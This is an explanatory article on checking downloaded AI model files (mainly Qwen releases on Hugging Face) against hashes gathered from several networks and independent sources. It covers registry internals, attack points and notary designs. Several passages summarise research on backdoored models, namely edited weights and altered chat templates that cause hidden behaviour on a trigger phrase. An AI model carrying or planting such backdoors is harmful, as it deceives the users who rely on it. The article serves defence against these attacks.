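# Checking a downloaded AI model by comparing hashes from several networks and from outside the registry

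## What is downloaded, and where it can be swapped

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Most people download these models from a registry, a service that stores and distributes model files. Hugging Face is the largest, and Alibaba runs another called ModelScope. A model file passes through many systems between the developer and the user's disk, and an attacker who controls one of them could replace the file.

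A user can check for such a swap with a hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any byte of the file changes. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with a reference hash for the same file. The reference hash can come from the registry, fetched through other networks, or from a source the registry does not control, such as the developer's own documentation. How well either comparison detects a swap depends on what the attacker changed and where on the route.

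### What a release contains

Qwen, the Alibaba group behind the open-weight models of that name, publishes its model Qwen3-8B on Hugging Face as fifteen files with a total size of 16.4 GB. Five of these hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and they make up nearly the whole volume. The rest is small:

- an index of 32.9 kB and a configuration file of 728 bytes
- a file of 239 bytes with settings for generating text
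- four files for the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes
- a licence, a model card (a description for readers) and a housekeeping file for the version-control system Git

Bigger models follow the same pattern. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-32B* page shows 65.5 GB, with the weights in seventeen files.

According to Hugging Face's guide *Loading models*, the company's Transformers library reads attributes such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size from the configuration, builds a model with random weights, and then replaces those with the published weights. The index maps each parameter to the file that holds it. Qwen3-8B includes no program code because Transformers already has the code for that architecture. Some other releases do include code, which the library runs only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.

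Weight files can also contain code. PyTorch models traditionally use pickle, a Python format whose files can execute instructions when loaded. Hugging Face calls pickle insecure and prefers safetensors, the format of the Qwen files. A safer format reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines how five widely used frameworks save and load models. It describes six previously unknown vulnerabilities through which a model file could run an attacker's code, including some in Keras's "safe mode" setting.

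An attacker can change how a model behaves by editing its weights, without adding any code. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports edited models in which certain inputs triggered a hidden behaviour 99.2% of the time on average, while general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models. Ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal such a change. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes cases in which flipping just one well-chosen bit in a weight file was enough to ruin the model's output.

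The small files in a release need checking as well as the weights. One of them usually contains the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text layout on which the developer trained the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only this template. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a trigger phrase appeared in the input, and they measured no loss without the phrase. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files. A user who hashes the five large files of Qwen3-8B and skips the other ten could therefore miss such an attack. To cover every file, the user needs a manifest, which lists all the files in a release with the hash of each.

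GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file, so a single hash covers them all. But developers mostly release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into the compressed files that people run. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. A converted file has a different hash from the original, so the original developer's hash can't be used to check it. The user needs a hash from the person who did the conversion, and may know nothing about that person.

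Releases also change after publication. The Qwen3-8B page lists eighteen changes, including an update to the tokenizer configuration about a month after the first upload. Genuine copies downloaded in different weeks can therefore differ, so comparing their hashes is useful only if they are the same revision.

### What a hash can establish

The hash function in most common use for this purpose is SHA-256. Its output is always 256 bits long, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a 4 GB weight file. *SHA-256 Hashing Explained* gives these two values:

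- "hello": `2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`
- "hello!": `ce06092fb948d9ffac7d1a376e404b26b7575bcc11ee05a4615fef4fec3a308b`

Adding one exclamation mark to the input produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. SHA-256 processes the input in blocks of 512 bits and combines each block with the result from the previous one, so a change anywhere carries through to the end. Readers can test their own hashing tool on the three letters "abc". According to *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*, the SHA-256 value must begin with `ba7816bf` and end with `f20015ad`.

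*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing all of GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. That delay matters for a server that reloads models all day, which is the case the paper addresses, but hardly matters for someone who downloads a model once.

A hash is far shorter than the file, so different files with the same hash must exist. The check is secure only if nobody can find them. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two versions of this requirement, and which one matters depends on who the attacker is.

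Second-preimage resistance means that, given one particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. This is the protection against an outsider. The genuine weight file already exists, its hash is public, and the attacker would need an altered file that happens to produce the same value. NIST expresses the difficulty in bits, where a strength of *b* bits means roughly 2^*b* attempts. For SHA-256 the strength is

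256 − log₂(file length in bits / 512).

The first weight file of Qwen3-8B is 4 GB, so the logarithm is about 26, which leaves about 230 bits. No computer that anyone knows how to build could carry out an attack that needs 2^230 attempts.

Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Because the attacker can design both files, the strength of SHA-256 drops to 128 bits, which is still far too strong to break. Collision resistance matters when the attacker is the publisher or someone with access to the publisher's computers. Without it, the attacker could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, show the harmless file to reviewers and send the harmful one to a chosen target, and every hash comparison would succeed. As far as anyone knows, SHA-256 prevents this.

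NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-1, an older hash function, at under 80 bits. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, and researchers have since produced collisions. SHA-1's second-preimage strength for a 4 GB file is still about 134 bits, so a match remains decent evidence that an outsider hasn't replaced the file. It is poor evidence that a dishonest publisher hasn't prepared two different files with the same hash. This has some practical importance because Git still identifies content by SHA-1 by default.

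With a sound hash function, equal hashes mean equal files, so the check depends on where the reference hash came from. *Extra*, a page of Aalto University course notes on hash functions, gives the standard advice, which is to download the file from a potentially unreliable source, such as a delivery network, and compare its hash with one from a reliable source. If an attacker can change both the file and the hash next to it, the two will match and the user won't detect the change.

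### The route from publisher to disk

The publisher, meaning the organisation or person who made the model, uploads the files through an account on the registry. The registry then handles large files differently from small ones. For example, Hugging Face's page for *qwen3_8b_en / model_00001.weights.h5*, which belongs to a copy of Qwen3-8B in another format, shows that the repository holds only a 136-byte text pointer, while the 10.6 GB file sits on a remote server. An attacker may therefore reach the registry's record of a file without reaching the file itself, or the reverse. Some registries don't have their own storage. PyTorch Hub, as Digregorio and colleagues describe it, collects only a small entry script for each model and leaves the models on GitHub.

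When a user requests a file, the registry's website directs the request to the storage, often through a delivery network, a set of servers in many regions that keep copies close to users. The download relies mainly on three internet protocols. DNS, the Domain Name System, translates a name such as huggingface.co into the numerical address of a server. Networks use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and this determines the path the data takes. TLS, Transport Layer Security, encrypts the connection and requires the server to prove, with a certificate from a recognised authority, that it is entitled to the name the user asked for. An attacker who diverts traffic by tampering with DNS or BGP therefore usually also needs a valid certificate, or ordinary software will refuse the connection.

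In a company, the file may pass through one more stage before it reaches the user's machine. Some firms run a proxy that decrypts the connection to inspect traffic, which works because the firm has set up its computers to accept the proxy's certificate. Others keep a cache, which saves the first copy of a large file and gives that copy to everyone who requests it later.

Counting back from the user to the publisher, there are six places where an attacker can swap the file:

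1. **Near the user.** This covers the user's machine, the local network and any company proxy or cache. The altered file reaches one person or one firm. It also covers tampering after the download: Gan and Ghodsi include the user's own storage among the targets, and for that reason they want a check every time a model loads.
2. **Near the server, or in routing.** The attacker intercepts traffic close to the registry, or interferes with the DNS records or BGP announcements that lead to it. This can affect many users at once, though sometimes only those in certain regions.
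3. **In the delivery network or the storage.** The attacker changes the stored file, or the copies on some delivery servers. TLS is no help, since the genuine server is sending the altered file. Gan and Ghodsi mention a related case with training datasets, in which an attacker obtains an expired domain name and with it control of the data that other people's links still point to.
4. **In the registry's database and website.** The attacker can change the registry's records, including the hash on display, so that the altered file and its listed hash agree.
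5. **In the publisher's account.** The attacker logs in as the publisher and uploads an altered file. The registry works exactly as it should and computes a correct hash of the wrong file. Tampering with an upload on its way to the registry has much the same result.
6. **At the publisher, before upload.** Someone alters the model during training or on the developer's machines. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. A hash that the publisher computes afterwards is a hash of the altered file.

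The places differ in who receives the altered copy. At places 1 and 2, the attacker can often reach only some users. An attacker at place 3 or 4 may be able to choose between altering the file for everybody and altering it for only a few users. The second tactic is selective substitution, which the security literature calls equivocation. It appeals to attackers because most users, and most researchers who examine the model, get the genuine file and see nothing wrong. However, it also leaves a difference between copies, which a comparison across networks can detect. A swap at place 5 or 6 normally leaves no such difference, because every user receives the same altered file.

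### Identical copies and safe models

A matching hash shows that two copies are identical. It is no evidence that the model is safe, however many networks or sources the user consults. If the publisher released a file with a hidden behaviour, knowingly or not, every unaltered copy has the same hash and all the comparisons succeed.

In a blog post on the machine learning supply chain, Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends that developers sign their models and that users verify them at every step. Google concludes that each user can then trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That seems a little generous, because a developer can still train a model badly or with bad intent. Sound infrastructure means that the file is the one the developer meant to release, and a signature ties it to the developer's name.

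This limit is likely to matter most often for the volunteer conversions. If a volunteer puts an altered chat template into a GGUF file and uploads it under their own name, every user who checks the file against the volunteer's hash will find that it matches, because nobody swapped the file between the upload and the download.

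## What the registry's own hash proves

The easiest reference hash to find is the one the registry lists for the file. Hugging Face shows it on the page of each large file, and its API, the interface that download programs use, returns the same value. A match rules out a damaged download and an attacker who could change only the stored file, but not an attacker who could also change the listing.

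### How Hugging Face records a file

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository. Whenever the publisher changes something, Git creates a commit, or revision, which is a snapshot of all the files with an identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters. The name `main` normally refers to the newest commit and moves when the publisher adds another.

Git hashes each file with SHA-1, writes the file names and hashes into a list, and hashes the list. It then hashes a short record that contains the list's hash, the previous commit's identifier, the author, the date and the message. This last hash is the commit identifier, so a change to any file changes it.

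Git handles files of several gigabytes poorly, so the repository stores a small pointer in place of each large file. The pointer uses the format of an extension called Git LFS (Large File Storage) and has three lines: the format version, the SHA-256 of the real file, and the file's size. For the 10.6 GB copy of Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier, these lines total 136 bytes, which matches the pointer size Hugging Face shows. Because the pointer is part of the commit, the commit identifier depends on the SHA-256 of the weights.

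Small files have no pointer. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the part of the company's Python client that fetches files, explains that the listed value is Git's SHA-1 for files stored in Git and SHA-256 for files in LFS. Git puts the word "blob" and the file's length in front of the content before hashing, so checking `config.json` by hand requires `git hash-object`, as `sha1sum` gives a different result.

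Hugging Face's newer storage system, Xet, splits files into chunks and identifies each file by a Xet-specific hash. This hash is separate from the SHA-256, and ordinary hashing tools don't reproduce it.

### What the client checks during a download

The Python client downloads a large file in four steps:

1. It requests the file's metadata from huggingface.co. The response contains the commit identifier, the listed hash, the size and the address of the data.
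2. It fetches the data, usually from another host. This is a delivery network for ordinary downloads, or the Xet storage servers.
3. For an ordinary download, it compares the number of bytes received with the listed size and reports an error if they differ.
4. It moves the file into a local cache and uses the listed hash as the file name.

The client doesn't compute the new file's SHA-256 at any of these steps. On the Xet route, it passes the Xet hash and the expected size to a separate package, `hf_xet`, and doesn't compute a SHA-256 afterwards either. Any hash check on that route would have to happen inside `hf_xet`, against a value that Hugging Face's servers supplied.

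A size check is good at finding interrupted downloads but nearly useless against an attacker, because changing a weight's value doesn't change how many bytes it takes up.

Step 4 is easy to misread. The client names each downloaded file in the cache after the hash in the registry's metadata, although Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* says that "the name of each file is their hash." If an altered file of the right size arrives by an ordinary download, the client stores it under the genuine file's hash, and the cache looks normal. The user can check the cached file by running `sha256sum` on it and comparing the result with its name. This doesn't work on many Windows machines, where the client can't create the links it needs and stores the files under their ordinary names.

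The Hugging Face client does compute a SHA-256 in one situation. If a large file is already in the user's chosen folder with no record of where it came from, the client hashes it to check whether it needs to download the file, evidently to save bandwidth. If the hashes differ, the client downloads a new copy but doesn't hash it.

Other programs are stricter. *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, a Rust downloader, has a function that computes the SHA-256 and compares it with the value in Hugging Face's metadata. *HfHub.Download*, an Elixir module, makes the check optional and also accepts an expected SHA-256 from the user. Accepting the user's value is the more valuable feature because the user can get that value from somewhere other than Hugging Face.

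Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has its own registry. According to ToolPry, a vendor of browser tools, Ollama verifies each model it downloads and names each stored file after its SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face, by contrast, uses Git's SHA-1 for some files and SHA-256 for others. ToolPry concludes that verification is "implicit" in the file name. As the Hugging Face cache shows, that follows only if the program computed the hash from the data before naming the file. A user who doubts it can hash the stored files and compare the results with their names. Either way, the expected hash comes from Ollama's registry, so the check has the same weakness as Hugging Face's listing.

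### What `hf cache verify` compares

Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes `hf cache verify`, a command that checks downloaded files against their checksums on the Hub, the company's registry. The command requests the list of files for a revision, matches it with the files on disk, hashes each local file and compares the result with the listed hash. It uses SHA-256 for large files and Git's SHA-1 for small ones. It works on the cache or any folder. If it finds a mismatch, it prints the details and exits with an error code, so an automated script can stop there.

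The command checks against `main` unless the user sets `--revision`, and `main` may have changed since the download. It also only warns about missing or extra files unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`. Some libraries look for optional files when they load a model, such as additional tokenizer files, so a file that someone has added to the folder could affect the model even if every listed file matches.

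The check is worth running, and it is much stronger than the size comparison during the download. But it gets its reference hashes from the registry when it runs.

### When the attacker changes the file, the listing or both

A is the hash of the genuine file, and B is the hash of the altered file. The two files are the same size.

| The attacker changes | Listed hash | Hash of the received file | Size check | Hash comparison |
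|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A | A | passes | match |
| the stored file | A | B | passes | mismatch |
| the stored file and its listing | B | B | passes | match |
| the listing | B | A | passes | mismatch |

Suppose an attacker replaces a weight file in storage with another of the same size, while the registry's database stays intact. The ordinary download finishes without an error because the size matches. When the user runs `hf cache verify`, the command computes the downloaded file's hash, B, receives the registry's hash, A, from huggingface.co and reports a mismatch. The comparison detects the replacement because the file and the registry's hash came from different systems. It would also detect a file replaced by an attacker who had taken over only the connection to the delivery network.

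Now suppose the attacker can also edit the database. The attacker hashes the altered file, which takes a minute or so, and replaces A with B in the record. The hash the user computes then matches the one the registry supplies. Running the command again, checking the website, calling the API or switching to a stricter download program gives the same answer. These methods all read the same record, so their agreement adds no evidence. Taking over the publisher's account gives the attacker the same result with less effort.

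To detect this, the user needs a reference hash that the attacker couldn't edit, such as one the user wrote down before the attack or one shipped in a program's code or a signed manifest.

The listed hash protects small files less than large ones, even against an attacker with limited access. According to Hugging Face's code, large files may come from a delivery network, while huggingface.co delivers the others itself. A configuration file or chat template therefore usually comes from the same host as its listed hash, and an attacker who can change that host's responses can make the two match. This gap matters because Fogel and colleagues carried out their attack by changing only a chat template.

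The client also lets users download from a mirror by setting a different endpoint in place of huggingface.co. The listed hash then comes from the mirror too, so if the mirror's operator is the attacker, a matching hash is no evidence that the file is genuine.

### Shortened hashes and weak hash functions

People often compare only the first few characters of a hash, and some tools and web pages display only those. Eight hexadecimal digits have 16^8 = 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so an attacker needs to try about that many altered files on average to find one whose hash starts with the same eight digits as the genuine file's.

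That is a small number for a computer. An attacker who varies a few unimportant bytes near the end of the file doesn't have to hash the whole file again for each trial, because SHA-256 works in blocks. If a processor hashes 100 GB in five minutes, it processes about 5 million 64-byte blocks per second. At one block per trial, 4.3 billion trials take around 14 minutes. With sixteen digits, the same processor would need more than 100,000 years. Specialised hardware would be much faster, but the user can avoid this risk by comparing all 64 digits, preferably with a program.

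Eight digits are even easier for a dishonest publisher to defeat, because the publisher can create both files and only has to find two whose digits agree. Among random values, that takes about 80,000 trials. Collision resistance is the difficulty of finding such a pair, while second-preimage resistance is the difficulty of matching an existing file.

The same difference matters for MD5, an old hash function with a 128-bit output that some download pages still use. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce one in seconds. With MD5, unlike SHA-256, a dishonest publisher can therefore prepare two files with the same hash, one for reviewers and one for the target.

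An outsider can't design both files, so they have to match the genuine one. By the reasoning that gave 230 bits for SHA-256, matching a 4 GB file under MD5 would take roughly 2^102 attempts, and no published method makes that practical. An MD5 match, like a SHA-1 match, is therefore fair evidence only against an outsider. Since SHA-256 protects against both attackers and takes little computation, a registry has no good reason to publish only an MD5 hash.

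### The file checked and the file loaded

A hash comparison applies only to the bytes that were hashed, as they were at that moment. If the program later loads different bytes, the earlier match doesn't cover them. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it takes several forms with models.

A script that loads a model by name without pinning a revision gets whatever `main` refers to that day, so the library may fetch a newer version than the one the user checked. To prevent this, the user records the full commit identifier and passes it to the client through `--revision`. A branch name isn't enough, and neither is a tag such as `v1.0`, because the publisher can delete a tag and create it again on another commit.

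A flaw in Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image-generation models, shows how short the interval can be. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports findings that the security firm Zafran published in July 2026. The library fetched a model in two requests and checked for custom code using the configuration from the first. If someone changed the repository before the second request, the library could run unchecked code even though the user hadn't turned on `trust_remote_code`.

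Zafran measured the interval at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download, before the user had a cached copy. The risk to any one user seems small, but in a repository with 100,000 first downloads a day, a download starts every 0.86 seconds, so a single well-prepared change would catch someone about a third of the time. Infosecurity Magazine also reports Zafran's view that an attacker using a popular repository could succeed statistically by making a brief change and then reverting it. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

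Comparing hashes wouldn't have prevented this attack, because each file could match its listing at the moment the registry sent it. Pinning a commit should have prevented it, since both requests would then return files from the same snapshot. The Python client already guarded against a similar problem within a single file by downloading from the address in the metadata response, so that a change between the metadata request and the download doesn't matter. A comment in Hugging Face's code calls such a change unlikely.

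Pinning a commit doesn't fully protect against altered files. When the user requests a full commit identifier and the file is already in the cache, the client returns the cached file without contacting the server or hashing anything, so tampering on the user's disk goes unnoticed unless the user runs a separate check. The client also doesn't recompute the commit identifier from the files, so a compromised registry could answer a request for the pinned commit with altered files and metadata, and the client would accept them.

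Git gives stronger protection because it computes identifiers from the data it receives. An altered pointer would produce a different commit identifier, which would not match the one the user recorded earlier. If they match, the user can compare the SHA-256 in the pointer with the hash of the downloaded weights. This check relies on the recorded commit identifier, which depends on SHA-1 and shares that function's weakness against a dishonest publisher.

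**Unchecked companion files.** Software that relies on SHA-256 alone can skip the small files, because Hugging Face lists no SHA-256 for them. For example, one application's manifest had an empty SHA-256 field for files such as `config.json`. The downloader compared the real hash with the empty field, so the check failed every time. A change on GitHub, *fix(model): skip sha256 check for non-LFS files in manifest pull*, made the application compare only the size of these files, and check nothing if the size is missing too. This stopped the failures but left the files open to tampering. Computing SHA-256 for all the files when creating the manifest would have solved both problems.

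**Checksum fields that the loader ignores.** Some model formats can include a checksum. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, can store weights in a separate file and record that file's checksum in the main one. *ONNX external_data checksum gap*, a report uploaded to Hugging Face, describes a test with a single weight. The main file contained the SHA-256 of a weights file with the value 1, but the actual weights file contained the value 999. The full model checker in ONNX 1.21.0 accepted the model, and ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 loaded it and returned 999 without a warning.

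This report comes from one person and covers only those two versions, though it includes the files and scripts needed to repeat the test. If it is right, the checksum field doesn't protect anyone who relies on the standard tools to read it. The page also lists its own files by only the first eight digits of their hashes, which is too few to rule out a substitute made by a determined attacker. For any format, it is safest to assume that an embedded checksum does nothing until somebody has shown that the loader rejects a wrong one.

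### Harmless mismatches

Most mismatches that users see probably aren't caused by attacks. Two files can hold the same model and still differ in their bytes, and comparing hashes doesn't show whether the difference is harmful.

Hugging Face's command-line guide lists the files that a download of the repository for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would fetch. They include eleven large weight files in the formats of different frameworks, ranging from 125.2 MB to 702.5 MB. Two of them, `model.safetensors` and `pytorch_model.bin`, are both listed at 548.1 MB. All eleven contain versions of GPT-2, but each format arranges or compresses the weights differently, so a hash for one file can't be used to check another.

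The common causes are:

- **Re-sharding.** Someone splits the same weights into a different number of files. No file in the new set then corresponds to a file in the old one.
- **Changed metadata.** A safetensors file begins with a header that describes its contents. An edit to a note in the header changes the file's hash and leaves the weights alone.
- **Conversion.** Moving a model from PyTorch's format to safetensors or GGUF changes the layout, even when every number stays the same.
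- **Quantization.** This stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, so the numbers themselves change.
- **A newer revision.** The user downloaded one commit and compared it with the listing for another.
- **Line endings.** Git on Windows can be set up to change the line endings in text files, which alters the hashes of small files such as configurations.

The first things to check are the revision and the exact file name, which are quick to look up and explain many mismatches. The next step is a fresh download, in case the first was incomplete. For re-sharding, changed metadata and lossless conversion, the user can load both versions and compare the weights number by number. The user should load them from a format that can't run code. The small files still need a separate check.

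Quantization is harder to check because it changes the numbers in the file. The user can download the original weights, check those, and repeat the quantization with the same tool version and settings. If the tool is deterministic, the result should match the volunteer's file. This takes far more work than comparing two hashes, and the user might as well keep the file they just made.

Most mismatches are harmless, but some aren't, and an attacker benefits if users have learned to dismiss the warning. A mismatch for the same file name at the same commit has few innocent explanations beyond a damaged download or changed line endings. If it persists after a new download, the user shouldn't load the file.

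### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi measured a time of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL. The model has 1.6 billion parameters at four bytes each, or about 6.4 GB, which implies a speed of roughly 250 MB per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor at several minutes. If that means five minutes, the speed is about 330 MB per second, which is fairly close to the first figure.

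At these speeds, hashing the 16.4 GB of Qwen3-8B should take about a minute, and the 65.5 GB of Qwen3-32B between three and four and a half minutes. A slow disk would make both take longer. Downloading Qwen3-8B at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 minutes, so hashing adds around 5% to the wait.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs describe deployments that verify dozens of model variants daily, which takes hours of processor time. They propose hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, which would also narrow the gap between checking the model and loading it. Their design hashes pieces of the model in parallel and combines the results in a tree, so that after a small update only the changed pieces need hashing again.

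They claim a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte. That looks optimistic, because they also give GPU memory speeds of 1 TB per second or more, and at 1 TB per second just reading a gigabyte takes a full millisecond. The top value of such a tree also differs from the plain SHA-256 of the file, so it can't be compared with the hash Hugging Face lists. Users who want to compare hashes across sources still need to compute the ordinary SHA-256 at least once.

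## How hashes from several networks are compared

An attacker who controls a user's network connection and can get past TLS can change both the file the user receives and the hash listed for it. The attacker normally can't change what the registry sends to a computer in another city with another internet provider. If the user collects the listed hash from several such computers and compares it with the hash of the file they received, a swapped file won't match.

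### The procedure for a model

1. Find the full commit identifier of the revision and use it in every later step.
2. From several networks, ask the registry which hash it lists for each file at that commit.
3. Download the files once, at the same commit, over the normal connection.
4. Compute the SHA-256 of each downloaded file.
5. Compare each result with all the listed values, over all 64 digits.

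The first step, fixing the commit, prevents false alarms. If the queries named only `main` and the publisher updated it halfway through, the vantage points would get different hashes even without tampering. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the Python library accepts only full-length commit identifiers. A fixed commit also protects against a moved branch or tag. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a Python security scanner, flags downloads that don't specify a fixed commit.

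The commit identifier reaches the user over the same connection as everything else, so it needs comparing too. This requires no extra request. The downloader hf-fetch-model makes one call to Hugging Face's API and gets back the file sizes, the SHA-256 of each large file and the commit that the revision currently refers to. A vantage point can make the same call and report all of it. If an attacker near the user has invented a commit, the vantage points will get an error when they ask for it.

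The vantage points don't need to download the weights. If the listed hash that a vantage point reports matches the hash of the user's file, the user has the file that the registry lists for that vantage point, since nobody can produce a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A full download at the vantage point would only show whether a user there would have received a good copy.

Fetching only the listing moves far less data than downloading the model at every vantage point. If five vantage points each downloaded the 16.4 GB of Qwen3-8B, they would move 82 GB on top of the user's own download. A test in Hugging Face's JavaScript library looks up one file of an older language model, BERT, at a fixed commit. The response gives the file's SHA-256, its size of 536,063,208 bytes, and the size of its pointer, which is 134 bytes. The Git LFS specification requires every pointer to be under 1,024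 bytes, however large the file. Even with a generous 10 kB each for the listing and the encrypted connection, five vantage points would move about 50 kB, less than a millionth of 82 GB.

Hugging Face's move to its newer storage system doesn't affect this comparison, because the new pointers still include the file's SHA-256, according to its *Xet History & Overview*.

For the small files, which have no listed SHA-256, the vantage points can download the files themselves and hash them. This adds little traffic.

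The vantage points' answers travel back to the user over the connection that the user doesn't trust, so an attacker there could rewrite them. A user who rents servers as vantage points can prevent this by fetching the results over an encrypted login whose key they recorded earlier. A user who asks a colleague in another country can have the colleague read out the hash over the phone.

### Perspectives and its notaries

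Checking a value from several networks is an older practice than model registries. *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) applied it to the public keys that servers use to identify themselves, mainly in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. No authority vouches for an SSH server's key, so most people accept whatever key they receive on the first connection, and their software warns them if the key changes later. An attacker present at the first connection can therefore substitute their own key.

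Perspectives adds a group of servers called notaries. Each notary regularly connects to many services, behaves like an ordinary client until it receives the service's key, and then disconnects. It stores every key with the periods when it saw only that key, then signs the whole record with its own private key.

When a user's program receives an unknown key from a server, it picks several notaries at random, requests their records for that server and checks the signatures. An attacker on the user's connection can't forge the signed records. Blocking them doesn't help the attacker either, because the program then has too few records to accept any key.

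Wendlandt and colleagues use two measures to decide whether to accept a key:

- **Quorum.** Take *n* notaries and a threshold *q*, with 0 ≤ *q* ≤ *n*. A key has quorum at time *t* if at least *q* of the *n* notaries report it as the server's key at time *t*.
- **Quorum duration.** A key has a quorum duration of *d* at time *t* if it had quorum at every moment *t′* with *t* − *d* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t*.

The notaries in the quorum may change during the period, as long as there are always enough of them. One example policy requires a quorum of three quarters of the notaries for more than a day. Raising either number makes it harder to pass off a false key, but also makes the program reject more genuine keys.

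Wendlandt and colleagues designed and tested the system for server keys. Using it for model hashes is an adaptation, and the two cases differ in important ways.

A file at a fixed commit should never change, whereas a server can change its key for good reasons that a notary can't distinguish from an attack. If a vantage point has recorded two different hashes for the same file at the same commit, something is wrong, and there is no need to wait before concluding this. Past records are therefore more useful for checking models than for checking keys, provided somebody recorded the hash before the attack.

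A notary that connects to a server receives the key itself, whereas a vantage point that queries a registry receives only the registry's database record for a file. The user makes up for this by hashing the downloaded file. Registries also identify themselves with TLS certificates, which most SSH servers lack. Comparing hashes from several networks is therefore most useful when TLS fails, for instance because an authority issued a certificate to the wrong person or a company proxy decrypts the traffic.

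The scale looks manageable. Wendlandt and colleagues estimated that a three-year-old computer running at half capacity could check 1.1 million servers a day, about six times the number of GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. But a user who wants such a service for models will probably have to set up a small one, and it will have a history only for the models it was already monitoring.

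### Which attacks the notaries detect

Wendlandt and colleagues worked out when a false key would be accepted, depending on which parts of the network an attacker controlled. The table gives their main results. "First use" means accepting any key on the first connection.

| The attacker controls | First use | With notaries |
|---|---|---|
| the user's connection | the attack succeeds | the user detects it |
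| the server's connection | the attack succeeds | the user detects it only if the attack is shorter than the required quorum duration |
| the user's connection and fewer than *q* notaries | the attack succeeds | the user detects it |
| the user's connection and at least *q* notaries | the attack succeeds | history protects the user until the attacker can falsify that too |
| only some notaries | no effect | no false key gets through, but the user may have to reject genuine ones |

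The first two rows matter most. If the attacker is near the user, every notary still receives the genuine key, so the user's false key doesn't match theirs. If the attacker is near the server, the notaries also connect through the attacker and all report the same false key that the user received. Only their older records then show that the key is new.

Attacks that manipulate DNS fall into the same two groups. Tampering with the user's DNS lookups works like an attack near the user, and tampering with the DNS records of the server's domain works like an attack near the server.

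The fourth row depends on a further safeguard. In the full design, other notaries keep copies of each notary's records, so an attacker who takes over one notary can't claim that a new key has been in use for months. Wendlandt and colleagues left this out of the version they released, partly because they ran all the notaries themselves. A user who runs five vantage points from one account also controls all of them, and an attacker who gets into that account can rewrite all the histories.

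Wendlandt and colleagues recommend querying 4 to 10 notaries. They expect most attacks to happen close to the user or close to the server. A few honest notaries are enough to detect an attack near the user, but no number of them can detect one near the server without records of earlier observations. The extra notaries are therefore mainly a backup in case some fail or turn malicious.

### DoubleCheck, a version without notaries

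*DoubleCheck* (Alicherry and Keromytis, 2009) removed the need for notaries. Its program fetches the server's key twice, once directly and once through Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that forwards traffic along random routes. The last relay, called the exit, contacts the server. If the two keys differ, the program breaks off the connection. If they match, it can accept the key or try again through another exit for more confidence.

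The paper stresses that the exit must look up the server's address. If the user's machine did the lookup, a falsified DNS answer would send both requests to the attacker, and the keys would match. The paper also warns that the exit itself may be hostile, which is a reason to use more than one exit.

In their tests, fetching an SSH key took 0.1 to 3.3 seconds directly and 4.5 to 14.8 seconds through Tor. For a model, only the listing has to go through Tor, so a delay of that size adds little to a download that takes many minutes.

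DoubleCheck keeps no history. It can't detect an attacker in the server's own network, because that attacker is on every route to the server. It is a quick way for one person to get a few more vantage points, but a registry may block Tor exits, in which case the user learns nothing.

### An example with five vantage points

A user has set up five vantage points in addition to their own connection. Each checks the registry's listing every hour and records it. The user accepts a file only if at least four of the five have recorded its hash without interruption for the past three days. The genuine file has the hash A, which all five have recorded for months.

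In an attack near the user, the attacker replaces both the file and the listing on the user's connection. The user's file has the hash B, and the listing on their screen also shows B, but all five vantage points show A. The user therefore rejects the file within seconds of finishing the hash.

**An attack near the registry.** At noon on Monday an attacker begins to intercept all traffic to the registry and serves the altered file with the listing B. By one o'clock all five vantage points show B. A user who downloads the model at noon on Tuesday finds that their file matches the listing at all five, but B has held quorum for only about a day, so under the rule they must wait. They never accept B if the attack ends on Wednesday, but if it is still running on Thursday afternoon, B has held quorum for three days and the rule allows them to accept it.

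For a fixed commit, the user can close that gap with a stricter rule that rejects any hash if the records contain a different one for the same file and commit. The vantage points recorded A for months, so B fails on Thursday and every day after. Perspectives does not include this rule, which would be unworkable for server keys.

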